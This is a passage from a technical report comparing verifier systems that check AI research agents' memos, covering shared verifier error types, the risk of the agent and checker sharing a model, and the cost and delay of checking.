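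Sending a paper to a person after any single flag would have caught all three. But if each run wrongly flagged 5% of honest papers, and the runs made independent mistakes, a person would have to review about 23% of honest papers. A program that compared the columns before and after would take less work and catch this particular fault more reliably.

A stronger verifier may still make the same kinds of errors as a weaker one. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier wrongly gave credit about one seventh as many times as their weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or matched the topic but not the claim. A developer can reduce the first type of error by splitting compound criteria, and could address the other two by requiring the verifier to quote the words that earn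 the credit.

DeepVerifier and DUET both used the same underlying model for the agent and its checker in their main tests, which makes shared errors more likely. DeepVerifier's targeted questions help because they bring in new evidence, but the agent that answers them can still misread a page. A judge model from another developer and regular human review of accepted claims, both recommended above for testing a verifier, are also useful here.

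### Cost and delay

The published costs come from different systems, so they allow only a rough comparison. Codex's memos cost about $1.50 each in Luo and colleagues' study. Checking all 50 claims in a memo with DeepFact-Eval would cost $58 at its published rate, or about $10.50 if it checked related claims in groups of ten. Checking every claim in each of four rounds of revision would cost $232, or about $42 with grouping.

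| Use | Likely cost for one memo | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with all claims checked individually, four rounds | $232 for checking | Each round has to wait for the last |
| Revision with three targeted questions, four rounds | About $14, if each question costs as much as one DeepFact-Eval check | Also sequential, but with far fewer searches |
| Selection from three drafts | About $4.50 for writing, plus the judging | Small, because the drafts can run in parallel |
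| Instructions improved with DUET | No extra checking for each memo | About 15 hours beforehand for one run on the finance benchmark |

DUET's 15 hours average two and a half minutes for each of the 360 memos. Gao and colleagues say that DUET uses about as many tokens and model calls as the methods with a fixed grader. In reinforcement learning, the verifier has to score every practice answer, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that developers still use weak verifiers partly because strong ones are expensive.

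For a single memo, one round of targeted questions about the most important claims probably gives the most benefit for the effort. DeepVerifier's largest gains came early, and the agent can leave a claim unchanged when the new evidence doesn't clearly contradict it.
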